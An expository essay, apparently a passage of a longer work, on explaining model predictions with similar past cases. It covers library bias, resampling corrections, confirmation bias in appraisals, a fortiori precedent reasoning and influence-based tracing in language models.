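Suppose a hospital stores one record per visit, and the ten records nearest to the present patient include six visits by the same person, who had a complication. The other four records belong to four people who didn't. The display would show a complication in six of ten similar cases, although only one of the five people had one. Nearest-neighbour searches are especially prone to this error because one person's records have almost the same features, so if one is close to the present case, they all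 are. The simplest remedy is to show only one record per person.

Developers also duplicate cases on purpose. When an outcome is rare, they may use random oversampling, which copies the cases with that outcome until they are as common as the others. A popular alternative called SMOTE creates artificial cases at points between real cases with the rare outcome. Claire and driver C both had accidents, so SMOTE could add a driver halfway between them who drives 875 miles a month, 27.5 per cent of them at night, and also had an accident. An artificial driver may help to train a model, but the insurer shouldn't present her to Sarah as a past customer.

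Real cases can mislead too if conditions have changed since they were recorded. *Inference-Time Prior Adaptation for Imbalanced Data Streams under Concept Drift* (Callies, Ntoutsi and Zimek, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of change. For the insurer, accidents could become rarer overall, the driving habits of people who have accidents could change, or the same habits could carry a different risk. For example, automatic braking might make driving 800 miles a month safer than it used to be, so cases from ten years ago that match Sarah's would make her risk look higher than it is.

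Their system searches only the latest 1,024 cases. To estimate how common each outcome is now, it compares the most recent 64 outcomes with the 64 before them. If the two groups don't differ significantly in a statistical test, it combines them and compares them with the previous 128, and so on. In simulations, the system was good at recognising both rare and common outcomes while their frequencies were changing. When nothing changed, it generally did worse than its competitors because it had thrown away useful cases. The right cut-off therefore depends on how fast conditions change. Printing the date next to each case at least lets the reader judge whether it is too old to be relevant.

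### Libraries balanced for training

If the case library is also the model's training data, the developer may have balanced it so that each outcome is equally common. Suppose 500 people in a population of 10,000 have an outcome, or 5 per cent. The developer keeps all 500 and a random 500 of the other 9,500, which is one in 19. If six of the ten cases nearest to the person being assessed had the outcome, the display shows 60 per cent. But each of the four cases without it represents 19 people in the population. Weighted to match the population, the count is 6 out of 82 (6 + 4 × 19), or about 7 per cent.

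The same correction in terms of odds is

corrected odds = f/(1 − f) × [ r/(1 − r) ] / [ s/(1 − s) ]

where f is the neighbour frequency, r is the rate in the population and s is the share of the library with the outcome. Here the odds are 1.5 × (1/19) / 1, or 0.079, which is again a probability of about 7 per cent. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) describes this kind of correction for the counts in any region of the feature space. With more than two outcomes, the developer can divide each outcome's count among the neighbours by its count in the library, multiply by its rate in the population, and rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent.

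| Neighbour frequency in the balanced library | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 60% | 7% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 50% |

If half the neighbours have the outcome, the person's risk is only average, and the chance of the outcome doesn't reach 50 per cent until 95 per cent of the neighbours have it. The correction also applies to the ends of a confidence interval, so when six of ten neighbours have the outcome, the interval of 31 to 83 per cent becomes 2 to 21 per cent. The correction has no effect when all ten neighbours have the outcome, because there are none without it to scale up.

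The correction is valid only if the library contains a fair sample of the people who had the outcome and a fair sample of those who didn't. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) calls this situation prior probability shift. It can arise when a study recruits patients and healthy people separately, when a developer resamples the data, or when a disease becomes more common but presents in the same way. The rate r must also be right for the people the display will serve, since a specialist clinic usually sees a disease more often than a family doctor does.

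The correction fails if the developer kept mostly difficult cases, such as healthy people who look like patients. The library would then hold more than one in 19 of the healthy people near the present case, so each one would represent fewer than 19 people. The true risk would therefore be higher than 7 per cent.

Zewen Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that correcting predicted probabilities for the outcome's true frequency fails when models built from decision trees are trained with SMOTE. SMOTE adds invented cases of the rare outcome, which change where that outcome appears among the features as well as how common it is. Recalibrating the models on held-out data worked better, reducing the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual rates from 6.1 to 2.1 percentage points across five datasets. An easier solution for a case display is to train the model on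 the balanced data but search for neighbours in the original records.

Some methods deliberately give rare outcomes extra weight so they aren't overlooked. *Maximally informative feature selection using Information Imbalance* (2024), on predicting the severity of COVID-19, divides each class's share of the neighbours by its share of all patients. Suppose severe disease occurred in 20 per cent of a patient's neighbours and 10 per cent of all patients, while mild disease occurred in 60 per cent of the neighbours and 75 per cent of all patients. The scores are 2 for severe and 0.8 for mild, so the method favours severe disease even though only one neighbour in five had it. This can be a sensible way to raise an alarm, but a display shouldn't present the score as a probability.

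### Keeping only the cases that agree

Even with a fair library, a search that keeps only cases with the predicted outcome will always seem to support the prediction, as it did with Sarah's five accident-free drivers. If the model had predicted an accident, a search of the same library would have supported that prediction just as strongly.

| Model's prediction | Five nearest drivers with that outcome | Agreement |
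|---|---|---|
| No accident | B, G, H, E, D | 5 of 5 |
| Accident | Claire, J, C, K, F | 5 of 5 |

The neighbour frequency of the predicted outcome is always 100 per cent, whether the model is right or wrong, so it gives Sarah no reason to change her mind about the prediction.

Liu and colleagues call a case chosen by this rule a justification. They contrast it with neutral decision support, which shows one case from each class and which they used in their butterfly and X-ray experiments.

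### Five pictures of birds

Nguyen and colleagues tested how this filter affects people's judgement. They used a model that identifies 200 bird species, and chose 300 photographs it had labelled correctly and 300 it had labelled wrongly. Each participant saw 30 of these photographs, one at a time, each with the model's label and five example pictures, and decided whether the label was right.

None of the 60 participants were bird experts. Of these, 33 saw five examples from the predicted species, and the other 27 saw the nearest example from each of the model's five most probable species. An appendix gives the group sizes as 35 and 25, but the number of answers fits 33 and 27.

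| | Predicted species only | Five likely species |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the label when the model was wrong | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Accepted the label when the model was right | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Correct decisions overall | 54.6% | 64.6% |

People who saw only the predicted species missed more than three quarters of the model's errors. A photograph of one kind of tern looks much like five pictures of another kind, and the display gave no sign that there were other candidates. People who saw five species caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected a fifth of the correct labels, while the first group rejected a tenth.

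The overall gain of ten points slightly overstates the improvement because, by chance, 53 per cent of the labels that the first group judged were wrong, compared with 50 per cent for the second. If half the labels had been wrong in both groups, the scores would have been 56.6 and 64.5 per cent, a gain of eight points. The second group was also more inclined to reject labels in general. In both groups, people rejected wrong labels about two and a half times as often as correct ones, so a rejection was equally good evidence of an error with either display. But an acceptance was better evidence that a label was correct with the second display. If half of all labels are wrong, an accepted label is right 54 per cent of the time with the first display and 61 per cent with the second.

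In practice, far fewer than half of the labels would be wrong, because the model is right about 88.6 per cent of the time. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, 1,000 ordinary photographs would give these results.

| | Predicted species only | Five likely species |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 114 | 25 | 56 |
| Correct labels rejected, out of 886 | 80 | 179 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 832 | 763 |

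The display with five species now gives the worse overall result, and accepting every label would give 886 correct decisions, more than either display. At these rates, showing five species leads to more correct decisions only if the model is wrong more than 29 per cent of the time. People who rarely encounter errors might reject fewer labels than the participants did, so the real figures could differ.

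Counting correct decisions treats every mistake as equally harmful, which is often wrong. The second display catches 31 more errors but also rejects 99 more correct labels, so it is worth using if a missed error does more than about three times as much harm as a needless rejection. That could easily be true in medicine, if rejecting a label only means asking a colleague to look at the scan. It is less likely in an emergency, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that showing several alternatives could reduce people's confidence too much in urgent, high-stakes decisions.

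### When people know the answer they need

Research on US house valuations shows that people can introduce the same bias without a program. A mortgage lender has an appraiser value the house before lending. The appraiser chooses the comparable houses, the adjustments to their prices and the weight each house gets. For a purchase, the appraiser also knows the agreed price. If the valuation is lower than that price, the buyer may need a bigger deposit, or the sale may fall through.

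In *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016) found 8,533 homes with two appraisals less than six months apart. Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, owned the homes after foreclosure and had hired the first appraiser before there was a buyer. The second appraiser worked for the buyer's lender and knew the agreed price. Nobody had altered the homes between the two appraisals.

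| | First appraiser, no agreed price yet | Second appraiser, knew the price |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of the comparables was above the agreed price | 67.7% | 81.7% |
| Average was still above it after adjustments | 44.1% | 82.2% |
| Final value equalled it exactly | 3.0% | 19.2% |
| Average gap between final value and agreed price | −1.0% | +4.0% |

Many of the foreclosed homes were among the cheapest in their neighbourhoods, so the comparables tended to be better houses, and correct adjustments should have lowered their prices. The first appraisers' adjustments did so, but after the second appraisers' adjustments, the comparables' average price was above the agreed price just as often as before. As a result, 92.7 per cent of the second valuations were at or above the agreed price, and on average they were 4.2 per cent higher than the first valuations, after allowing for changes in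 local house prices. In the published version of the study, Eriksen and colleagues put the difference at 4.2 to 8.3 per cent.

The two appraisers often rated the same house differently. Their ratings matched 60 per cent of the time for quality and 56 per cent for condition. The second appraisers gave slightly higher ratings, but most of the disagreement went in both directions, which looks more like confusion about the rating scales than bias. Even so, any search that relies on such ratings could match the same house to different past cases depending on who had rated it.

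A larger study, *The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Collateral Valuation* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues), covers 6.5 million appraisals from 2013 to 2017. On average, appraisers reported about 34 possible comparables and used 3.9 of them. They had plenty of room to choose convenient ones, but the data include no descriptions of the houses they passed over, so bias at this step can't be tested cleanly.

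The clearest evidence of bias comes from how appraisers weight the comparables. Suppose the agreed price is $300,000 and the adjusted prices of three comparables are $285,000, $295,000 and $305,000. Equal weights give $295,000, which is too low to support the agreed price. Weights of 10, 20 and 70 per cent give $301,000. When the equally weighted average was below the agreed price, appraisers chose unequal weights that raised the valuation to that price or above in 69 per cent of cases. When the average was already high enough, they chose weights that lowered the valuation below the agreed price in fewer than 0.5 per cent of cases. Unequal weighting raised the share of valuations at or above the agreed price from 75 to 92 per cent, a difference of about 1.1 million homes.

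An appraiser can reasonably treat the agreed price as evidence of what a house is worth and give more weight to the most similar comparables, but these reasons would justify moving valuations down towards the agreed price as readily as up. The pattern also hardly changed when Eriksen and colleagues allowed for whether the nearest or most similar comparable was expensive. It was strongest when appraisers were dealing with the loan officers and estate agents they worked with most often.

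A doctor who sees a model's prediction before browsing a list of similar patients is in much the same position as the second appraiser. She can always find a reason to discount the patients who don't fit, and she may not notice she is doing it. A hospital can reduce this risk by fixing the search and the weights in advance and by showing her the cases before the prediction.

Those precautions don't help if someone has altered the descriptions of the cases. *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* looked at houses that the same appraiser had described more than once. Some appraisers appeared to understate a comparable's features when the agreed price of the house for sale was above a computer's estimate of its value. If a comparable seems smaller than it is, the house for sale looks better beside it and the adjusted price goes up. Among borrowers whose loans were large relative to the value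 of their homes, those whose appraisals contained such inconsistencies were 9.8 per cent more likely to fall seriously behind on their payments.

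## Can a single past case justify a prediction?

An outcome count depends on how many similar cases the library holds and how they were chosen. Lawyers often argue from a single past case instead. Suppose a bank's model predicts that Ruth will repay a loan. The bank points to an earlier borrower who earned less than Ruth, owed more and had missed more payments, yet still repaid, so Ruth should repay too. This is an a fortiori argument, in which the present case is at least as strong as a past one that had the predicted outcome.

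### When a past case binds

The argument needs features whose directions are known. A higher income makes repayment more likely, while more debt and more missed payments make it less likely. Let dᵢ be +1 if higher values of feature i favour outcome y, and −1 if lower values do. A past case x′ with outcome y binds the present case x to that outcome if

dᵢ xᵢ ≥ dᵢ x′ᵢ for every feature i

which means that the present case is at least as favourable to y on every feature. Ties count, and all the signs flip for the opposite outcome. The table compares Ruth with three invented borrowers.

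| | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Outcome | Binds Ruth's case to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | $32,000 | $6,000 | 1 | predicted to repay | – |
| Adam | $28,000 | $9,000 | 2 | repaid | repayment |
| Beth | $31,000 | $5,000 | 1 | repaid | nothing |
| Carl | $40,000 | $4,000 | 0 | defaulted | default |

Adam was weaker than Ruth on all three features and still repaid, so by the a fortiori argument, Ruth should be predicted to repay too. Beth was much more like Ruth and also repaid, but she owed $1,000 less, which may have made the difference. Carl was stronger than Ruth on all three features and still defaulted, so by the same argument, Ruth should be predicted to default. Adam's and Carl's cases conflict, and the a fortiori argument provides no way to choose between them. If the bank showed Ruth only Adam's case, she wouldn't know about the conflict.

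Only the order of the values matters, so the bank doesn't have to choose units, weights or k. But many past cases have no bearing on the present one. If p features are independent and never tie, the chance that one random case is weaker than another on all of them is 1/2^p, which is one in eight for three features and about one in a thousand for ten. Real features are correlated, and those with only two values often tie, so binding cases are more common than this. Even so, *Combining A Fortiori Reasoning and a Similarity Measure in Case-Based Reasoning*, a master's thesis from Utrecht, reports that the method leaves a significant number of new cases undecided, and adds a similarity measure to deal with them.

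### Showing a case nearer the boundary

In 2004, Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues used a related idea to choose which case to display, and called it explanation-oriented retrieval. *KLEOR* (Cummins and Bridge, 2006) illustrates it with a friend who thinks you are too drunk to drive. She could mention someone of your sex and weight who had eaten as little as you and drunk less, but was still over the limit. That person lies between you and the decision boundary, where the prediction changes. Your nearest neighbour might have drunk slightly more than you, which would make his case less convincing.

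Doyle's group scored each past case's usefulness on every feature, then took a weighted average of the scores. If the prediction is "over the limit", someone who drank less than you scores highly, though the score falls slowly as the gap widens. Someone who drank more scores poorly. An expert has to draw a separate scoring curve for each feature and outcome.

KLEOR avoids this work by using ordinary similarity. It finds the nearest unlike neighbour (skipping some stray ones), then shows the case most similar to that neighbour among those with the predicted outcome. Two stricter versions also require the case shown to lie between the present case and the unlike neighbour, either in overall similarity or on as many features as possible. None of the versions guarantees a binding case. Someone who weighed more than you and drank less may also have eaten a smaller meal, which weakens the comparison.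 An unusual case can also distort the search. If Carl is the only defaulter in the library, the simplest version shows Beth, because she is more like Carl than Adam is.

In the 2004 test, an expert chose between the nearest neighbour and a case nearer the boundary in nine comparisons, and preferred the case nearer the boundary in eight. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the present case. Cummins and Bridge then used records of 127 drinkers in Dublin pubs and asked 30 staff and students in their department which of two cases better convinced them of a prediction. Each method appeared in 90 comparisons.

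| How the program chose the case | Times preferred, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Expert-drawn curves | 14 |
| KLEOR, most similar to the unlike neighbour | 61 |
| KLEOR, between the two in overall similarity | 36 |
| KLEOR, between the two on most features | 57 |

Cummins and Bridge acknowledge that the curves may have been wrong for this task. The experiment left out nearest neighbours, so it can't show whether people prefer cases near the boundary to those closest to the one being predicted. Every prediction was also correct, and the same cases might have been just as convincing in support of wrong predictions. Cummins and Bridge add that wrongly recorded cases tend to lie near the boundary, where these methods search for cases.

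### Arguing from precedent

John Horty's 2011 theory of legal precedent treats past decisions as binding in the a fortiori sense. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a 30-year-old with five prior offences whom a court has judged to be at high risk of reoffending. If youth and prior offences both count towards risk, the court must also judge a 24-year-old with ten prior offences to be high risk. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines following precedent as making each new decision so that the record of cases stays consistent. If no past case binds the court, it can decide either way.

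*A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (Prakken and Ratsma, 2022) applies the theory to machine learning by treating the training data as decided cases. Its explanation is a debate between a defender and an opponent of the model's prediction. Suppose Adam is not in the library. The defender cites Beth, who repaid. The opponent distinguishes her case by pointing out that Ruth owes $1,000 more. The defender replies that Ruth's extra $1,000 of income compensates for the debt. The opponent can also cite Carl as a counterexample. The defender answers that, if we accept the compensation, we can treat Beth's case as if she had Ruth's income and debt, and it would then bind Ruth's case to repayment.

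The defender can always win this debate if there is a past case to cite and a reply to every difference, and the rules accept "this difference doesn't matter" as a reply. Winning is therefore no evidence that the prediction is right. The bank gets a list of the assumptions it has to accept. In this example, they are that $1,000 of yearly income makes up for $1,000 of debt and that a precedent for repayment can stand despite Carl. A loan officer might well reject both. Prakken and Ratsma say their method justifies a prediction without explaining how the model reached it. The choice of case can also be fairly arbitrary. In their full-size tests on three datasets, an average of 77 to 106 past cases tied as the best to cite.

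Beth's case might also bind if the bank reasons in steps. It could first use income and debt to decide whether a borrower can afford the loan, then combine that conclusion with the payment record. If it decides that both Beth and Ruth can afford the loan, the $1,000 no longer matters. Several recent models of precedent work this way, including *Rule-based Classifier Models* (2025), which also accounts for the rules used at each step. Trevor Bench-Capon has objected that such models leave out how strongly the facts support an intermediate conclusion, since Beth may afford the loan easily and Ruth only just. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) defend van Woerkom's version against this objection in *Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint*. A model could keep the missing information by grading the intermediate conclusion, for example on a scale of one to ten.

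### How often precedents conflict

Van Woerkom and colleagues measured how many cases in real and artificial datasets are free of conflict, meaning no case with the opposite outcome binds them. They set each feature's direction from the data, using either its correlation with the outcome or a logistic regression on all the features together.

| Data | Cases | Free of conflict (correlation) | Free of conflict (regression) |
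|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, edible or poisonous | 8,124 | 98.8% | 100% |
| University applicants, admitted or not | 500 | 80.2% | 91.2% |
| Phone customers, stayed or left | 7,010 | 59.2% | 95.6% |
| Defendants, reoffended or not | 5,873 | 8.1% | 8.1% |

They take the improvement for phone customers as a sign that regression sets the directions better. But much of it seems to come from having fewer precedents of any kind, since precedents that don't bind anyone can't conflict. The number of customers whose own outcome had no binding case behind it rose from 1,259 to 6,009.

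Two defendants account for much of the conflict in the Florida records. A 23-year-old man facing a felony charge, with 11 prior offences and 70 days in jail, did not reoffend. His case binds 4,036 others to a prediction of not reoffending, but 1,765 of them did reoffend. A 49-year-old woman with a minor charge and no prior offences did reoffend. Her case binds about 5,000 others to a prediction of reoffending, but some 2,300 of them did not.

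Two conflicting records can both be correct, because a low-risk person sometimes reoffends when a higher-risk person does not. People making judgements, however, can try to be consistent. To illustrate this, van Woerkom and colleagues kept only age and prior offences and replaced the real outcomes with the verdicts of a simple risk rule. This necessarily removed all the conflicts, because the rule never rates someone as safer for being younger or having more prior offences.

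Real risk judgements were less consistent. *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom and colleagues, 2024) examined the scores that COMPAS, a commercial program, gave to defendants in the same county. At most 14 per cent of the scores were free of conflict, probably because the public data lack some of the features COMPAS uses. Suppose a 30-year-old with one prior offence scores 5 for risk, while a 25-year-old with two scores only 4. The scores seem inconsistent, but the older defendant's much worse drug problem, missing from the data, explains the difference. COMPAS also recommends a level of supervision, based mainly on risk scores that the data do include. With directions set by hand, these recommendations were fully consistent with the ten-point scores. The analysis also found errors in how the dataset converts raw scores into ten-point ones, so looking for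 conflicts can help check a library for errors.

### What a binding case supports

Some features have no fixed direction. Low and high blood pressure can both be signs of disease, and a borrower with no debt may be careful or may have been unable to borrow. Van Woerkom and colleagues also tested a fictional benefit for pensioners visiting a spouse in hospital. In-patients' spouses qualify if they live near the hospital, and out-patients' spouses if they live far away. In a simplified version of the data, a single refusal bound every pensioner who was entitled to the money. Features can also interact. In an example they quote from Prakken and Sartor, rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but together may be a reason to go.

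A wrongly recorded case can do similar damage. If Adam defaulted but a clerk entered "repaid", his case still binds Ruth's, however many correct records point the other way. In Prakken and Ratsma's version of the phone data, more than half of the customers were in conflict, but removing 11 per cent of them resolved every conflict. Cleaning a library this way would be risky, because some of the removed cases may be accurate records of unusual people.

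A binding case also doesn't show how likely a prediction is to be right. Prakken and Ratsma checked how often ordinary models' predictions had a binding case. For phone customers, one existed for 96.9 per cent of correct predictions and 93.5 per cent of wrong ones. At those rates, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time would be right only 81 per cent of the time when a binding case exists. For university applicants, the shares were 95.1 and 68.8 per cent, so the lack of a binding case would at least be a useful warning there. Binding cases are easy to find in a large library. Even if people like Adam have only a 30 per cent chance of repaying, some will repay, and any one of those who do binds Ruth's case.

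The bank can learn more by combining the argument with a count. If the directions are right, Ruth's chance of repaying is at least as high as that of anyone weaker on every feature. Suppose the library is a fair sample, and 45 of the 50 borrowers who were weaker than Ruth on every feature repaid. Her chance should then be at least about 90 per cent or, more cautiously, 79 per cent, the low end of the Wilson interval. Unlike an ordinary neighbour frequency, this estimate doesn't require the 50 borrowers to be similar to her.

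A single precedent is more useful for challenging a decision than for justifying a prediction. If the bank lent to Adam and refuses Ruth, she can ask what makes her application worse than his, whether or not he repaid. The bank could still answer that lending to Adam was a mistake. In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) favour explanations framed as arguments largely because people can contest them, but they list testing in courts as future work. The Dutch national police already use a fortiori reasoning in a system that helps staff identify fraudulent web shops.

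## Do the retrieved cases show why the model made its prediction?

A past case can be a good argument for a prediction even if it played no special part in producing that prediction. If a separate search found the case, as in Keane and Kenny's twin-systems, the search results can point to a different prediction from the model's, and a reader who sees only the retrieved cases may attribute reasoning to the model that it didn't use.

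### When the neighbours contradict the model

Dodge and colleagues measured how often this happens with the logistic regression that scored Iliana. They trained it on 4,222 defendants and tested it on 1,056 others, where it was right about 67 per cent of the time. For each test defendant, a second program looked for training records that matched on every feature and calculated what share had the predicted outcome. In 16 per cent of the test cases, fewer than half of the matching records had that outcome, so the explanation contradicted the prediction. In 24 per cent, the share was between 45 and 55 per cent, which hardly supports any prediction. The two groups overlap, so between 24 and 40 per cent of the explanations had at least one of these problems.

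The model may be right even when the exact matches contradict its prediction. Its estimate for Iliana also draws on everyone who shares only her age band or only her number of prior convictions. If ten people match her exactly, that broader estimate may be more reliable than the reoffending rate among those ten. If 500 people match her and most of them didn't reoffend, the model probably hasn't fully captured how the features combine.

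The researchers also tested how people react to such explanations. They recruited 160 people online and gave each of them one of four styles.

| Style | What the participant learned |
|---|---|
| Influence | How strongly each feature value pushes the model towards either prediction |
| Demographic | What share of past defendants in each category had the predicted outcome |
| Sensitivity | Which changes to this defendant's record would change the prediction |
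| Case-based | How many identical past defendants had the predicted outcome |

For each of six defendants, participants made their own prediction, then saw the model's prediction with its explanation and rated the fairness of the software's method on a seven-point scale. Case-based explanations got the lowest ratings, but the evidence for this is weak. The differences from the influence style (p = 0.06) and the demographic style (p = 0.08) were only marginally significant, and only after the researchers allowed for participants' existing views on machine learning and on the use of race.

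In written comments, some participants judged the model as if it made predictions by comparing defendants with similar people, which it didn't. One objected that the software had compared a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended. Others debated whether comparing people with similar histories is a fair way to decide.

Even so, the case-based style seems to have helped people notice unfairness in particular cases. For 23 test defendants, changing the recorded race would have changed the model's prediction. Participants rated predictions for such defendants as less fair than the others. This gap was larger with the sensitivity style than with the influence style (p = 0.02). It was also larger with the case-based style than with the influence style, though again the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). These defendants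 were all very close to the model's cut-off, where identical people tend to split almost evenly. Participants could therefore see from the count that the decision was close, but not that race had tipped it, which the sensitivity explanation stated directly.

### Dodge's case against the method

Three years later, Dodge gave four arguments that case-based explanations are a bad idea unless the model is nearest neighbours or something like it.

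One problem with explaining predictions by similar cases is that people dislike it. Besides the experiment above, Dodge cites a study by Binns and colleagues whose participants also rated this style worst, mainly when they could compare it with others. But a low rating doesn't always mean an explanation is bad. Someone who trusts a prediction less because the outcomes of identical people split almost evenly has learned something true about the evidence. A more serious problem is that examples can persuade people to follow wrong advice, as they did in a study by van der Waa and colleagues that Dodge also cites.

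Another objection in the paper is that the method relies on distance, which means little if important features are missing or if the same distance matters more in some places than in others. A developer can answer part of this objection, but only for claims about the model, by measuring distance with the model's own representation, as Keane and colleagues do in their search by contributions. In one example, a network misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 1. The search returns a training image of a 1 that resembles the 6, which helps show how the mistake arose.

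The more closely the search follows the model, the more likely the neighbours it finds are to agree with the prediction, even when the prediction is wrong. Neighbours found on the raw features are less useful for explaining the model's reasoning but provide a more independent check on its answer. A developer has to decide whether the display is meant to explain the reasoning or check the answer.

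Dodge's third argument is that the evidence is too weak to support the claim. Dodge compares explanations with the legal scale of proof, which runs from mere speculation to absolute certainty, and likens case-based explanation to the fallacy of proof by example. An explanation can even contradict the prediction it is meant to support, as when a model labels something an A although only a tenth of the nearby cases are As. This is a good objection to presenting the count as the model's reason. But a contradictory count is still very useful as evidence about the outcome. If only four of ten people identical to Iliana had reoffended, a judge should want to know that before relying on a prediction that she will reoffend. Courts also combine many pieces of evidence, and no single piece has to meet the whole burden of proof.

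The remaining argument is that developers may be unable to show the training data because it is private or, as with the text used to train the language model GPT-3, hard to search. This limits where the method can be used, but it doesn't apply where suitable records exist.

The sensitivity style is one of the alternatives Dodge considers better. For Sarah, the explanation would be that the model would have predicted an accident if she drove more than 850 miles a month. This is exactly true of the model and describes its behaviour more precisely than any list of neighbours does. But it would be just as true if the model were useless at predicting accidents. Dodge is right that sensitivity better explains a logistic regression's prediction, but the neighbours are more useful for judging whether to believe it.

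### Three tests for a similarity measure

Some similarity measures are clearly unsuitable if a developer wants neighbours that reflect the model. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa and colleagues proposed three minimal tests for similarity measures and ran them on image, text and tabular data.

The model randomisation test ranks the training cases by similarity, once with the trained model and once with random weights. A similarity measure fails if the two rankings are strongly correlated. The identical class test requires the most similar training case to belong to the class that the model predicted. Otherwise the explanation would be "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog". The identical subclass test trains a model on merged classes, such as cats and frogs grouped as animals. The training case most similar to a cat must then be another cat, even though frogs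 have the same label.

| Similarity measure | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance on raw features | failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Cosine on the last hidden layer | passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Influence function | passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Cosine of gradients | passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

An influence function estimates how much worse the model would do on the present case if a given training case had been left out. Influence functions did badly here because a few training cases have very large gradients. Suppose an ordinary case has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the present case, while an unusual one has a length of 20 and a cosine of 0.1. Multiplying length by cosine gives 0.9 and 2, so the unusual case ranks higher. Hanawa and colleagues found that the same few images were retrieved for many unrelated queries. Cosine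 similarity fixes this problem by removing the lengths.

The near-perfect score on the class test has a simpler cause, which the logistic version of Sarah's model makes visible. Leaving out the constant term, the gradient for a past driver is

(p − y) x

where x is the driver's list of features, p is the model's accident probability, and y is 1 if the driver had an accident and 0 if not. Since p is between 0 and 1, the factor p − y is negative for everyone who had an accident and positive for everyone who didn't. Cosine similarity ignores the size of this factor but keeps its sign. For Sarah, y is the predicted outcome, no accident. Driver B, who had no accident, keeps an ordinary cosine of 0.999. Claire's ordinary cosine is also 0.999, but her accident turns it into −0.999, which makes her the least similar of the ten past customers.

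Gradient cosine therefore passes the class test largely by using the recorded outcomes to choose the cases. A display based on it has the same fault as one that keeps only cases with the predicted outcome. In this small model, the weights of 1 and 2 also drop out of the calculation, so any model of this form that predicted no accident for Sarah would produce the same ranking. A random model that predicted an accident would reverse the ranking. If half of the random models did this, the average correlation would be zero, and the measure would pass the randomisation test too. In a deep network, the gradients also depend on the hidden layers, so the comparison uses more of the model.

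Hanawa and colleagues describe the class and subclass tests as checks on plausibility, meaning whether an explanation would convince a user. Only the randomisation test concerns faithfulness. Failing it is a good reason to reject a measure as an account of the model, but passing it shows only that the model has some effect on the ranking.

### Similar cases and influential cases

Another reason the influence function scores poorly is that it measures influence rather than similarity. A training case is influential if removing it and retraining would change the prediction, and such a case need not resemble the present one.

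Suppose an insurer predicts yearly claims by fitting a straight line to data from four past customers. Three of them drove 600, 700 and 800 miles a month and claimed $400 each. The fourth drove 2,000 miles a month and claimed $2,000. For a new customer who drives 1,000 miles a month, the line predicts $770.

| Customer removed before refitting | New prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 800 miles, the most similar | $815 | +$45 |
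| 2,000 miles, the least similar | $400 | −$370 |

A display of similar cases would show three people who each claimed $400, and the new customer might reasonably ask why her figure is nearly twice as high. It is that high because of the driver at 2,000 miles, whom the search would list last.

Even a very similar case can have no influence on the prediction. If a one-neighbour model bases its prediction on Claire, and the library contains another driver with the same record and outcome, removing just one of them doesn't change the prediction, but removing both does.

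Retraining a large model once for every training case would take an impractical amount of computation, so researchers estimate each case's influence on a prediction from gradients. The usual estimate multiplies the gradient of the present case by that of the training case, after correcting for how sharply the model's error curves in each direction. It approximates the effect of small changes to the trained model and can be inaccurate for large ones.

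### Tracing a language model's answers

The largest tests of whether similar cases are also the influential ones have used language models, which generate text by predicting the next word. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with eight billion parameters on 365 million passages from the web. They then searched the whole collection for the passages behind the model's answers about 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located.

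*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compares three search methods. BM25, a standard formula, ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It needs no access to the model, and *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) used it as a baseline. Gecko compares representations from a separate network. TrackStar, the 2024 paper's own method, compares the model's gradients. To measure influence, the paper trains the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and records how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

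| Search | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had 2.5 times as much effect on the model. In a smaller test on sentences from Wikipedia, even sentences known to state the fact had less effect (0.52 per cent) than those TrackStar chose (0.90 per cent).

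Some of the influential passages are puzzling as explanations. For the answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, it was a biography of a California professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have predicted the city from the name. If so, the professor's biography is a more accurate explanation than an article stating where Shumye died, which would wrongly suggest that the model had learned that fact. Other results were noise, such as a gaming podcast retrieved for the answer that Cadillac originated in Detroit.

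The influence test somewhat favours TrackStar, because an extra training step moves the model along a passage's gradient, and TrackStar selects passages by their gradients. The test also measures the effect of training on a passage again at the end of training. Chang and colleagues point out that a model may learn common facts early, after which the gradients show little sign of the passages it learned them from. But the gap between the two kinds of passage narrowed as models grew and trained for longer, with the passages TrackStar found becoming more likely to state the fact.

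A method called MAGIC comes closer to answering the removal question by working backwards through the entire training run. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how advocacy on Wikipedia affects language models, applied it alongside TrackStar to the same 72 documents. MAGIC's scores depend on the order in which the model saw the documents, so the researchers repeated the analysis with five random orders. Unlike its similarity to the query, a training document's influence therefore depends partly on when the model saw it.

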